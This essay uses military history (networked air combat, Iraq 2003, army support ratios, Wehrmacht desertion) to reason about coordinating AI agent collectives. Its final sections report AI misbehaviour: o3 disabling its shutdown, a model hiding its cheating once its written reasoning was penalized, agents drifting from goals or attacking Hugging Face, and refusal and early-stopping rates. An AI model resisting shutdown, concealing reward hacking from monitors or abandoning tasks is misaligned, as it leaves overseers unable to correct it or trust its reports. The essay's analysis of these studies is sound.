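The best evidence for the theory comes from fighter aircraft. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties to compare F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot, on screen, every aircraft that anyone on the network has detected. A radar plane directed both groups. Their opponents had only voice radio, and the fights ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen.

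RAND, an American research organization, later concluded that Link 16 helped because it shared aircraft positions much faster than voice radio. The radar plane's controllers could read out about three positions every ten seconds, and a position older than that was almost useless at jet speeds. With nine aircraft in the air, reading out all nine positions took thirty seconds, by which time six were out of date. Link 16 could carry 128 positions every second. Pilots said they spent less time building a picture of the battle in their heads and more time deciding what to do. A wingman, who usually guards his leader, could attack as well. One fighter could also chase an enemy towards others waiting with their radars switched off.

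Two other comparisons were less tidy. Researchers compared a traditional light infantry brigade with a brigade equipped with digital networks and Stryker armoured vehicles, which went through a certification exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. AFCEA's *War Validates Netcentricity Concept* reports the results. Costanza gives the Pentagon's figures for a 1997 Army experiment with a networked division.

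| Comparison | Measure | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15s by day | Opponents shot down per loss | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| F-15s by night | Opponents shot down per loss | 3.62 | 9.40 |
| Stryker and light infantry brigades | Own casualties per enemy casualty | 10 | 1 |
| Stryker and light infantry brigades | Time to plan a key engagement | 24 hours | 3 hours |
| 1997 division | Time for the division to plan | 72 hours | 12 hours |
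| 1997 division | Time to process a call for artillery fire | 3 minutes | 30 seconds |

The F-15s with Link 16 did about 2.6 times better, and since the two groups flew the same aircraft with similar training, the data link is the most likely cause. It is less certain that the link worked as the theory describes. RAND had numbers for the information pilots received and the aircraft they shot down, but for the steps in between it relied on formal interviews with two pilots and conversations with four more.

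The Stryker comparison can't isolate the network's effect, because the Stryker brigade rode in armoured vehicles while light infantry mostly walks. The right comparison would have been a brigade with the same vehicles and old radios.

Some of the people testing the theory had also invented it. Cebrowski headed the Office of Force Transformation, the Pentagon office that sponsored the RAND studies. Garstka worked there and monitored the Link 16 study, and RAND thanked him for his "significant personal contributions". Garstka told AFCEA that networked forces outfight others across the board. The Air Force had counted its kills before the office existed, so the inventors' involvement casts the least doubt on its result.

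Air combat also suits the theory unusually well. In the engagement that RAND modelled, the radar plane could see every aircraft, friendly or hostile. Enemy ground forces are harder to track because they can hide, for example by parking in a village.

### Millennium Challenge, 2002

In July and August 2002 the US military tested its new ideas in Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, using both live troops and computer simulation. The American side, called Blue, had a shared picture of the battle and a large database meant to reveal how the enemy's whole system worked. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, called Red.

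Van Riper expected Blue to listen to his radios and telephones, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with signal lights. When Blue demanded his surrender, he struck first with a salvo of cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats. The simulation recorded sixteen American warships sunk, including an aircraft carrier. The organizers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They later told Red to expose some of its air defences, and Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander in protest.

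The organizers had a reasonable case for restarting, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the plan. Their case for telling Red how to fight, and then treating Blue's victory as support for the new concepts, was much weaker. A simulated attack doesn't prove that real missiles would have sunk sixteen ships, and couriers may have worked better in the exercise than they would under bombing. But Blue learned little from its sensors about an opponent who avoided using radio, and its database did not predict his actions.

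### Objective Peach, April 2003

By the time American and British forces invaded Iraq the next spring, the US Army had fitted tanks, helicopters and command vehicles with Blue Force Tracking, a system that shows friendly units on a digital map. Officers from company commanders to generals could see nearly the same map of their own forces. AFCEA reports that in the western desert, 35 special forces teams used other linked networks to work with aircraft from several countries, and no aircraft hit friendly troops.

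On 2 April Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's armoured battalion seized Objective Peach, a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad. Another brigade, due four hours later, took a different route and ran into ground its vehicles could not cross. Nobody had told Marcone about the change, but he saw on his screen where the brigade had gone. He realized he would have to hold the bridge alone and moved his battalion into a hasty defence.

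Marcone knew far less about the Iraqis. He told a journalist in 2004 that he had received one useful report, of a single brigade moving south from Baghdad's airport. At about three in the morning on 3 April, a much larger force attacked. He estimated it at 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 other armoured vehicles and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers, against about 1,000 of his own. He reached a surveillance aircraft by voice radio only after the attack began, and then learned how many more Iraqis were coming. His battalion held, with help from artillery that could fire very close to his men because the gunners could see where his men were.

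Marcone needed to know where both American and Iraqi forces were that night, but the network reliably showed him only the American ones. Each American vehicle calculated its position by satellite and sent it in a short message. Iraqi vehicles sent no such messages, so someone had to detect them, identify them and pass on a report, and those reports travelled on a different network from the one that supplied the map of friendly forces.

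That second network worked worst at the front. Much of it depended on equipment that worked only after troops had stopped and put up antennas, and the advance was too fast for that. Generals had vehicles that could stop, connect to a satellite and download the enemy picture, but battalion commanders on the move mostly could not get it. Garstka thought people with both pictures had assumed everyone else saw them too, so they may not have known that anyone needed a warning.

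He also suspected that Marcone's division lacked practice with the system. The 4th Infantry Division had trained with it for longer and had learned to build up a picture of the enemy from its soldiers' own reports. The case study was unfinished when he said this, and he acknowledged that Marcone's division might simply have outrun the aircraft and analysts who were watching the ground ahead of it.

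### McChrystal's task force

General Stanley McChrystal, who led the American special operations command that hunted al-Qaeda in Iraq from 2003 to 2008, used shared information differently. He held a daily video conference with his units, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government. By his account, it eventually included about 7,000 people and lasted up to two hours. He also posted capable people from one unit to another so that each side had someone it trusted in the other.

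At the same time, he delegated decisions to his subordinates. They had been waking him to approve strikes, and he concluded that he seldom knew anything they didn't. He expected delegation to make decisions faster and slightly worse, but he thought their quality also improved.

In August 2004 the task force carried out 18 raids in Iraq. Two years later it was carrying out about 300 a month, nearly 17 times as many, and McChrystal wrote that it had done so with only small increases in people and money. If 7,000 people each spend two hours a day on the conference call, they use 14,000 hours, or the working day of 1,750 people. The call was worth that time only because a raid depended on knowledge scattered among agencies that did not normally talk to each other.

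The raid figures can't show how much of the increase came from sharing information and delegating, because the task force also gained surveillance aircraft, better ways of tracing telephones and two years of experience. Analysts got faster at searching captured phones and papers, so one raid could supply the addresses for the next. The number of raids also measures effort rather than results. Violence in Iraq worsened during 2006 while the raids multiplied, and it fell sharply only in the second half of 2007, after the United States had sent about 30,000 more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. McChrystal's command is therefore good evidence that sharing information widely can support delegation at high speed, but much weaker evidence that the combination won the campaign.

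### From shared maps to the Agent Network

Network-centric warfare lost its influence on American planning during the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, though much of the technology remained. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes the concept's "tempting promise" to remove the fog of war and its effect on purchases such as the Army's Future Combat Systems, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009.

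The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme puts data from all of a headquarters' functions into one shared layer. Its Maven Smart System uses AI to search satellite images for targets. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites public reports that this once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. In Ukraine, the DELTA system combines drone video and other reports on one map for the whole military, and in a 2024 NATO exercise it worked with 15 command systems from ten countries.

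The US Department of War announced Agent Network, its programme of AI agents for commanders, on 25 June 2026. According to MeriTalk, its first uses will be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". The department's AI office leads it together with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Units will use agents from a common network, so they won't have to build their own tools. Officials say people will keep supervisory roles and make the judgment in every targeting decision. The announcement included no test results, so it is evidence of the department's plans but not of the agents' abilities.

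Matei and Reed argue that units at the front should send up large amounts of data and that AI should send back only the little each unit needs, instead of giving everyone the same picture. They cite research which found that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. In their example, a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut receives a single alert about a halted armoured column, which the software suggests may be an artillery staging point. He asks for a strike without looking at the underlying video.

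This would have suited Marcone, who needed one warning, not a general's map. It works only if the system selects the fact that matters to him. The captain also cannot tell whether the software has misread the column, because the software has removed the evidence he would need to check.

### What sharing data leaves open

Even if the network at Objective Peach had worked perfectly and Marcone had watched every Iraqi vehicle leave the airport, he would still have had to decide whether the column meant to attack his bridge, reinforce another position or run away. All three could look the same for the first hour. A commander has to infer an enemy's intention from the positions that sensors detect, and the enemy may be trying to mislead him.

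AI agents can share much more than positions. A company can let each agent read the others' full records, including the commands they ran, the results and the reasoning they wrote down. Marcone could see on his screen that the other brigade had taken a new route, but an agent in his place could also have looked up why. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its action, but it still provides far more information than an icon on a map. An agent can also search the records for whatever concerns the file or customer it is working on.

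The records contain only what some agent has seen. If no agent has asked a customer what she meant by "urgent", the records will not show it, however complete they are. In ordinary software work the agents can often find out by running the program or asking, and nobody is trying to deceive them. Agents that defend a computer network against an intruder are closer to Marcone's position. They can read all of their own side's work and still not know what the intruder plans to do next.

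Agents can also misunderstand a report they have all read. An error message that says "access denied" may mean an expired password, a deliberate restriction or an attack. If ten copies of one model pick the same wrong explanation, a supervisor may mistake their agreement for ten separate confirmations. Costanza summarizes the Navy's studies of self-synchronization in 2000 and 2001, in which researchers treated trust as the critical condition and defined it as knowing that others will interpret events and respond predictably. Prussian staff schooling gave officers much the same assurance, but it also led them to share some mistakes.

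A shared picture also doesn't determine who should act. Suppose 20 identical agents notice the same broken test at the same moment, and none has been told to repair it. If all of them start work, 19 waste their effort and may overwrite one another's changes. If each assumes that another will do it, the test stays broken. If they all follow the same rule and cannot communicate, the best they can do is each act with a probability of one in 20. Exactly one agent then takes the job 38% of the time, nobody does 36% of the time, and two or more do 26% of the time.

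The practical remedy is a shared list on which the first agent to enter its name owns the repair. Software can do this easily, and it works well as long as every agent checks the list before starting. Agents can't tell from the list which of two repairs to do when there is time for only one. Someone with authority over both has to decide, or has to have stated the purpose clearly enough for the agents to work it out.

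## Combat and support troops in the US Army, 1918–2005

The map on Marcone's screen depended on soldiers who never came near his bridge. They installed the transmitters, ran the satellite links and repaired whatever broke. Armies call the troops who fight the teeth and everyone who supports them the tail. The tooth-to-tail ratio compares their numbers, so a force in which 40 per cent of the troops fight has a ratio of 1 to 1.5. The tail includes the people who coordinate the force, so breaking it down shows what share of a large group works on coordination.

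### Counting teeth and tail

The simplest way to estimate the Army's share of combat troops is to count the soldiers in its divisions, which were its basic fighting formations for most of the twentieth century. Planners divide an army's total strength by its number of divisions to get the division slice, which the U.S. Army Military History Institute's *Division Slice & Tooth-to-Tail Ratio* (2006) describes as a planning factor for estimating supplies. The American force in France in November 1918 had 1,866,164 soldiers and 30 fighting divisions, a slice of about 62,200. Each division had 28,105 soldiers, so 45 per cent of the force served in divisions. That figure excludes artillery and other combat units outside the divisions, but includes the divisions' own cooks and clerks.

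McGrath (2007), in *The Other End of the Spear*, a study for the Army's own history press, therefore also went through the lists unit by unit and sorted companies and staffs into four categories:

- **Combat:** infantry, tanks, artillery, combat engineers, attack helicopters and similar units.
- **Logistics:** supply, transport, repair and medical care for the fighting units.
- **Life support:** building and running camps and bases, with services such as recreation and legal offices.
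- **Headquarters:** the staffs of every unit above a company, with the signallers, intelligence units and clerks who serve them.

By this method, 53 per cent of the 1918 force were combat troops. Unit lists still overstate the share of combat troops, because commanders often give support jobs to soldiers who are still listed as riflemen.

The table gives McGrath's percentages for five wars. Where life support has no figure, the logistics figure includes it. The last column gives headquarters as a share of the tail alone.

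| Force | Combat | Logistics | Life support | Headquarters | Headquarters as % of tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, November 1918 | 53 | 39 | – | 8 | 17 |
| Europe, April 1945 | 39 | 45 | – | 16 | 26 |
| Vietnam, April 1968 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 30 | 46 |
| Persian Gulf, March 1991 | 30 | 42 | – | 28 | 40 |
| Iraq, January 2005, soldiers only | 40 | 36 | – | 24 | 40 |
| Iraq, with contractors | 28 | 41 | 15 | 17 | 23 |
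| Iraq and Kuwait, with contractors | 25 | 43 | 13 | 18 | 24 |

The Vietnam row, based on unit lists, shows slightly fewer than two support soldiers for every combat soldier. Critics of the war often claimed there were ten, and the veteran David Hackworth put it at eleven. At ten to one, the seven American divisions there could have had only about 4,800 combat soldiers each, but each had roughly 9,800.

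In the Iraq rows, the combat share depends heavily on who is counted. The Army had 135,000 soldiers in the country, and McGrath estimates that 58,000 civilian contractors worked alongside them, many in jobs that soldiers had once done. About 30,000 more troops in Kuwait mostly handled supply. Counting both groups cuts the combat share from 40 to 25 per cent, although the number of fighters in Iraq is the same.

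He also calculates that the combat share has fallen by about two percentage points from each major deployment to the next since 1945. That trend depends on the lowest Iraq figure, which includes contractors. If only soldiers are counted, the share is almost flat. Including contractors is reasonable, but the figures for earlier deployments leave them out, even though construction firms employed tens of thousands of people in Vietnam.

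### Why the tail grew

Machines need fuel, spare parts and mechanics. In 1945 logistics troops made up 14 per cent of an American infantry division and 21 per cent of an armoured one. The M1 tank of the 1980s used three times as much fuel as the M60 it replaced.

McGrath attributes the largest single change in the combat share, its fall from 53 per cent in 1918 to 39 per cent in 1945, to the switch to motor vehicles. His figures make this less certain. Of the 14 points lost, eight went to headquarters and only six to logistics. He also counted 241,613 engineers as combat troops in 1918, although some ran railways. If all of them were counted as support troops, the combat share in 1918 would be 40 per cent, almost the same as in 1945.

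The share of combat troops also depends on distance and conditions in the theatre. American troops in 1918 landed in a country with working ports, railways and allied armies already in place, while those in 1944 had to fight their way ashore. Combat troops made up 42 per cent of American soldiers in Korea in 1953, or 33 per cent if the 78,000 who supplied them from Japan are included.

Headquarters staffs also grew. In 1776 an American infantry regiment of 733 men had 13 headquarters staff. Part of the later growth came from an attempt to save manpower. General Lesley McNair, who organized the Army's ground forces in the Second World War, kept divisions small and held extra tanks, anti-aircraft guns and engineers in a common pool to lend out as needed. The pooled units needed their own commanders and clerks. By April 1945 the Army in Europe had 234 headquarters for pooled units and 725 self-contained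 battalions, and their staffs accounted for 42 per cent of all its headquarters troops.

Splitting a force into smaller units also raises the share of its troops who work in headquarters. The armoured division of 1974 had 11 tank and infantry battalions, up from six in 1945, but only 55 per cent more combat soldiers in them. Over the same period, headquarters troops rose from 21 to 35 per cent of the division.

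### How much of the tail is coordination

Supply and life support together make up most of the tail in every row of the table. The exception in McGrath's study is the peacetime army in Germany in 1974, where 38 per cent of the force were headquarters troops and 35 per cent were in supply and life support.

His headquarters category only approximates coordination. It includes military bands and the police who guard a command post, and it leaves out the captains and sergeants who spend much of a battle coordinating their own companies. Even so, the shares from 1945 onward, between 16 and 38 per cent, mostly exceed the tenth to a fifth of a group that a hierarchy would need for supervisors alone, without the signallers, clerks, drivers and guards that an army's supervisors also need.

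Headquarters grew for decades while communications improved, but later shrank. A reorganization in the 1980s cut the headquarters share of an armoured division from 35 to 25 per cent, even though the division gained a new aviation headquarters.

### Does a long tail mean waste?

In 1974 Congress passed an amendment, sponsored by Senator Sam Nunn, that ordered the armed forces to remove 18,000 support posts from Europe and let them add combat posts instead. By 1976 the Army had gone from 13.5 divisions to 16 with about the same number of soldiers, largely by moving some supply and combat units into the reserves. Many senior officers thought the cut had gone too far, and in 1980 the chief of staff, General Edward Meyer, called the Army "hollow". He was also referring to shortages of people and modern equipment, so his remark is weak evidence that the loss of support units weakened the Army.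 Brocard's refuelling delays at Sedan and Ney's tiny staff at Dennewitz are clearer cases of too little support.

The ratio compares numbers of people and leaves out what they achieve. Suppose one force has 500 fighters and 500 supporters, and another has 300 fighters and 700 supporters. If the extra supporters bring enough ammunition and repair enough vehicles to double what each fighter can do, the second force does the work of 600 fighters.

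The right balance between combat and support troops can also change during a war. In November 1918 the Americans in France broke up a newly arrived combat division to reinforce their supply services. In the winter of 1944–45 the Army retrained supply and headquarters soldiers as infantry after heavier losses than planners had expected. It could spare these soldiers, which suggests that it had some surplus support troops in 1944.

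A large support operation can also weaken the combat force it serves. *On Point II*, an Army history of the campaign in Iraq, describes large, comfortable bases that protected soldiers. Far fewer soldiers worked outside these bases than the troop total suggested, although the Army's counterinsurgency doctrine called for close contact with local people. Two combat brigades mainly guarded bases and the convoys between them.

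### What an AI collective still needs

Most of the life-support category disappears for an AI collective. Agents don't eat, draw pay, fall ill or go on leave, and nobody has to build them a camp. Life support made up 12 to 15 per cent of the American forces in Vietnam and Iraq. Part of logistics would go too, including the medical units that formed much of the tail in 1991. The people who run the collective still need all these things, but there may be few of them. Other kinds of support remain in a different form:

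| Army support | Nearest equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Fuel | Electricity |
| Vehicle repair and spare parts | Replacing failed chips and servers, and cooling them |
| Transport | Moving data between storage, agents and tools |
| Guarding bases and convoys | Keeping intruders out and limiting what each agent can reach |
| Headquarters | Orchestrators, shared records and the checking of work |

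Electricity, hardware and cooling needs grow roughly in proportion to the amount of computing. Power usage effectiveness, a data centre's rough equivalent of the tooth-to-tail ratio, is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. At a value of 1.2, every 100 kilowatts of computing needs another 20, mostly for cooling. Security needs depend more on what the agents can access. Ten agents with access to customers' bank details may need more protection than a thousand working on an isolated copy of a program.

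A company that rents its computing pays for the hardware, electricity and cooling in the price of each token, so it may not count them as support. Its collective then appears to use little support, as the Army in Iraq does when its contractors are not counted.

Spending can still rise quickly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only about 1.7, so spending per request rose more than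 tenfold. The requests also got larger, so some of the money bought more code.

### The load on reviewers

At the same company, AI tools had written about 90 per cent of pull requests by April 2026, and the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each had about twice as many pull requests to check.

Instead, it relied more on automated review. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while an AI tool reviewed 84 per cent, up from 19 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on fewer requests, about 21 per cent compared with 39 per cent before, while approvals without any comment stayed at about half.

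He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix from the same author than by a new feature. These signals are coarse, as they point out, and would not reveal a defect that nobody had noticed yet or code that had become harder to maintain.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, conducted in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Keeping up had become harder for 56 per cent and easier for 22 per cent. Most had used AI to review code and thought it made their reviews faster and better, but they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, perhaps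 because people with the most to review were the most likely to try it. Only 9 per cent of the developers invited took part, and those struggling with review may have been more likely to respond.

Of the reviewers asked, 71 per cent also said they now concentrated more on design and intent, much as a commander does under mission command. But authors seemed to understand their own work less. Among respondents who compared the present with the time before AI tools, 49 per cent said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26 per cent said less often. Grant could check Sherman's understanding from his reply, but these reviewers sometimes had nobody to ask. One of the remedies the developers rated most helpful was to have authors or automated checks do more of the work before a request reached a reviewer.

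These studies provide the nearest measured equivalent to the tail of an AI collective. Six to ten hours is 15 to 25 per cent of a 40-hour week, close to the headquarters share in Europe in 1945 or among soldiers in Iraq. The match means little, because McGrath counted people by their jobs, while the survey measured hours worked by people who also write code. Those hours include reviewing that developers already did before AI tools arrived, and some of it served to teach colleagues as well as to catch mistakes.

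Both studies also describe people checking work that other people submitted, usually with AI's help. If agents checked one another's work, a collective would need fewer human hours and more computing, but it would be more exposed to correlated errors. Researchers have begun to use controlled experiments to measure how much effort teams of agents spend on coordination.

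## Cohesion and desertion in the German army, 1939–1945

Delegation works only if most subordinates keep to the task when nobody is watching. Mission command relies on a company captain to look for another road when he finds his own flooded and his radio dead. He could instead wait in a dry barn until morning without anyone knowing, and the division's roster would still list him because it records only who belongs to the division.

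### Armies that watched their own men

Many eighteenth-century commanders doubted that their soldiers would stay without supervision. They kept infantry in tight lines partly because inaccurate muskets had to be fired in volleys, and partly so that officers and sergeants could see every man. Frederick the Great began his instructions to his generals, written in the 1740s, with rules against desertion. He told them to avoid camping near large woods and marching at night, to send men for water or straw only under an officer, and to keep cavalry patrols around the camp.

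These precautions made armies slower. A general who had to keep his men in sight could not let them scatter to find food, as Napoleon's corps did, so he depended on wagons and depots. Historians now doubt that fear of officers alone held such armies together. Ilya Berkovich, in *Motivation in War* (2017), argues that honour and loyalty to comrades mattered to ordinary soldiers too. Frederick's rules are therefore better evidence of what commanders feared than of how most soldiers behaved.

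### The small group

The Wehrmacht, the German armed forces of 1935–1945, gave its soldiers far more freedom than Frederick had. It was losing the war from 1943, but most of its men fought on until the last months. *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (Shils and Janowitz, 1948) drew mainly on interviews with German prisoners to explain this. The two sociologists had worked in Allied psychological warfare and wanted to know why propaganda had persuaded so few Germans to give up.

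Shils and Janowitz (1948) credited the German army's cohesion to the primary group, the few men with whom a soldier ate, slept and fought. They argued that it gave him esteem, affection and protection, and that while it lasted he kept fighting, largely regardless of his politics. They found few deserters in the west, and many of those had never fitted into their units. Fritz (1996), in *We are Trying... to Change the Face of the World*, quotes their view that Nazi convictions sustained the army "only to a very slight extent". He also points out that they qualified this view by describing a hard core of fervent Nazis and admitting that most of the rank and file believed in Hitler's good intentions until quite late in the war.

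Prisoners could describe what soldiers cared about better than official files can, but they had good reason to play down Nazism to their captors. They had also fought in the west, while most of the German army spent most of the war fighting the Soviet Union.

According to Fritz, Victor Madej argued in 1978 that good organization, training and skill produced the army's cohesion, not the other way round. Martin van Creveld combined the two views in 1982, arguing that the German soldier fought because he belonged to a well-led team that he thought treated him fairly.

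### Losses in the east

The historian Omer Bartov, who worked from the records of divisions on the eastern front, objected that the small groups there did not last. The letters Fritz quotes support him. In July 1941 one soldier wrote that his division had fallen below half its strength and lost 80 per cent of its officers, yet remained in action. That autumn a corporal reported 75 per cent casualties in his company, which had 20 men left in late October. A group of ten men contains 45 pairs of comrades. After 75 per cent casualties, two or three men remain, and they make at most three pairs.

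In *Hitler's Army* (1991), Bartov concluded that two other things held the army together. One was belief, which schools, the Hitler Youth and the army had taught the men before and during the war. The other was brutal discipline. According to a review on the history site Not Even Past, soldiers faced execution for any sign of shirking but could terrorize civilians with impunity.

Divisional records are good evidence of how many men a unit lost and what propaganda it received, but much weaker evidence that the men believed the propaganda. Letters are better evidence of belief, though soldiers knew that a censor might read them and that they could be executed for criticizing the government. Fritz still finds the letters useful, because many passed through unopened and nobody forced a man to praise Hitler.

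Bartov's argument also doesn't account for how quickly survivors and replacements can form a new group of friends under fire after heavy losses destroy the old one. Weapons and Warfare maintains that each division's men were alike enough for group loyalty to survive most of the war. In 1983, Elliot Chodoff offered a compromise, arguing that ideology helped bring men to the battle and that group loyalty took over once it began. His account fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, although it is hard to test.

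### What the courts did

Peifer (2025), in *No Mercy*, puts the number of Germans executed for desertion in the Second World War at 16,000 to 18,000. Imperial Germany had executed fewer than 100 in the First World War. German officers and military lawyers blamed the collapse of 1918 partly on lenient courts and resolved to be pitiless in the next war. Peifer treats that explanation as part of the myth that traitors at home had stabbed an unbeaten army in the back.

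Hitler had already written in *Mein Kampf*, "At the front a man can die, as a deserter he must die" (quoted in Wette, 2004, *Deserteure der Wehrmacht rehabilitiert*). His sentencing guidelines of April 1940 set out when the death penalty was required and when it was merely appropriate. According to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2013), an educational centre, the courts grew harsher after 1942–43, and orders near the end of the war removed even minimal legal procedure.

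Published totals differ mostly because they cover different offences and because some count sentences while others count executions. History Today's review of Douglas Carl Peifer's *Hitler's Deserters* gives one estimate. A question to the government in the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives another, citing the historians Manfred Messerschmidt and Fritz Wüllner.

| Estimate | What it counts | Where it appears |
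|---|---|---|
| 16,000–18,000 | Executions for desertion | Peifer |
| 18,000–22,000 | Executions for desertion and other offences | Messerschmidt, cited by Peifer |
| 18,000–20,000 | Death sentences for desertion, subversion and treason | History Today |
| About 30,000 | Death sentences for desertion, refusing service and undermining the war effort, of which about 20,000 led to execution | Wette |
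| About 50,000 more | Sentences by summary courts near the end, usually carried out at once | Bundestag question |

The last figure is the least certain because summary courts left few records. Almost 20 million men served in the Wehrmacht, so even by the more certain figures it executed roughly one in every 1,200 for desertion.

These totals show how the courts behaved, but not whether the threat kept men at the front. The United States executed one soldier for desertion in the same war, Britain had abolished the death penalty for it in 1930, and neither army collapsed. But both were winning from 1943, and their soldiers were not defending their own towns against the Red Army, so the comparison doesn't prove that the threat had no effect on German soldiers.

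History Today reports that Peifer found war weariness, fear, homesickness and family troubles in the court files far more often than moral or political objections. The files leave out deserters who were never caught, who may have had different reasons. The defendants were also on trial for their lives, so they had good reason to hide a political motive.

### Ukraine and Russia, 2025–2026

Ukrainian law distinguishes absence without leave (AWOL), where a soldier intends to return, from desertion, where he does not. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's AWOL and military desertion crisis* reports a record 21,602 AWOL and desertion cases in October 2025. Prosecutors stopped publishing monthly figures in November, and in January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that 200,000 soldiers were absent.

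Later totals are estimates, many of them from Russian media, which have an interest in making the problem look bad. Mail.ru's *Около 80 тысяч человек сбежало из ВСУ с начала 2026 года* (2026) puts new absences since January at 70,000 to 80,000 and the total at 250,000 to 270,000, with 3,000 to 4,000 soldiers returning each month. Those numbers are consistent with Fedorov's, but they rest on the assumption that soldiers kept leaving at the late-2025 rate.

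Convictions for absence rose by almost 44 per cent during 2026, which Lenta.ru's *На Украине резко подскочил уровень дезертирства* (2026) presents as a jump in desertion. Courts often convict people long after the offence, so they may only be working through old cases. Lenta.ru's *Нацполиция Украины раскрыла данные о числе найденых дезертиров ВСУ* (2026) cites Ukrainian police, who registered 33,800 reports in eighteen months, about 1,900 a month, and located 12,500 of the soldiers. The monthly figure is far lower than the number of prosecutors' cases, so the police are evidently counting something narrower.

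Many of the absent had not given up on the war. Some soldiers left to join another unit without the paperwork. A deputy platoon commander told the Kyiv Independent that he left after about half of the 40 to 50 men he served with had died, because his superiors kept ordering missions that he thought wasted lives. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026) reports up to 380 cases a month in one brigade when Ihor Mykhailenko took command in spring 2026. He credits new leadership for the improvement since then, but as the brigade's commander he is not a neutral judge. Others left during training in Germany, when they were safest. *Ukrainian soldiers use training in Germany to desert* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites a German newspaper's count of more than 80 such desertions in a single state.

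Ukrainian law punishes going AWOL with 5 to 10 years in prison. A soldier who has seen half his unit die, and who knows that the police find few of those who leave, may well prefer that risk to the front.

Russia publishes even less. By May 2025 the independent Russian outlet Mediazona had counted more than 20,000 criminal cases against soldiers who avoided service, about 18,000 of them for absence without leave. The count is a minimum, because Russian commanders also send soldiers who went absent straight back to assault units without a trial. The difference between the Russian and Ukrainian totals therefore can't show which army's soldiers were more willing to fight.

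### What could hold an agent to its task

An AI agent has no body to protect or home to return to, so it lacks two of a soldier's motives for deserting. Experiments have, however, produced something resembling fear. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. o3 disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow it. Unlike a deserter, who leaves his post against orders, o3 stayed at its task.

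When AI agents resisted shutdown in tests, the cause was probably conflicting orders rather than fear. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, notes that the agent was told both to finish the problems and to let the machine stop. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the models complied. Grouchy's two instructions on the afternoon of Waterloo conflicted in a similar way, and nobody told him which came first.

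Fatigue has a closer counterpart in AI agents. They don't get tired, but over a long task their first instructions make up a shrinking share of the text they have in view. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal for trading simulated shares while the surroundings pushed them towards a different one. Every model drifted to some extent, though the best stayed almost perfectly on its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A company can replace a drifting agent with a fresh copy in seconds, and the replacement needs only good notes.

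AI agents mostly lack comradeship. Copies on one job usually haven't worked together before and don't expect to again, although some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gave up their own runs for the group. Agents also don't need comrades to endure danger, whereas soldiers did. The losses Bartov described would matter less for agents too, because a new copy has the same training as the one it replaces, while a recruit arriving at a shattered German company knew nobody and had little experience.

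Executing one copy of an agent would not deter the others, because they won't remember it. The nearest thing to discipline is training, in which developers reward some behaviour and penalize the rest before the agents start work. Training reaches every copy at once, but harsh penalties can teach agents to hide their intentions. Harsh courts had a similar effect on German soldiers, who risked death for criticizing the regime and learned what to leave out of their letters. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and wrote down its intention to cheat. When the researchers penalized those written thoughts heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

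Of the forces that kept soldiers fighting, belief in the cause is the one with the best substitute in agents. Developers can train a model towards certain aims and values, and an orchestrator can state the purpose of each job, but neither guarantees that the agent will act on that purpose when a shortcut appears. Loyalty also does harm when the cause is bad. The soldiers Bartov studied fought hard for a regime that was murdering millions of people. In 2002 Germany annulled the Nazi courts' convictions of deserters, after two decades of campaigning and historical research had changed how many Germans saw these men. A collective whose agents can never refuse an order would be dangerous if someone with bad aims controlled it.

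### Refusing, stopping early, cheating and obeying the wrong voice

Unjustified refusal seems to be rare. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that the model refused less than 0.1% of harmless requests in testing. Anthropic ran these tests itself, using single questions, and an agent has many more chances to refuse during a long task.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs by teams of agents. About 6 per cent of the failures were agents stopping too early, about 7 per cent were agents wandering off the task, and 12 per cent were agents not recognizing when the work was finished. These are shares of all failures, so they don't give the chance that a given run will fail.

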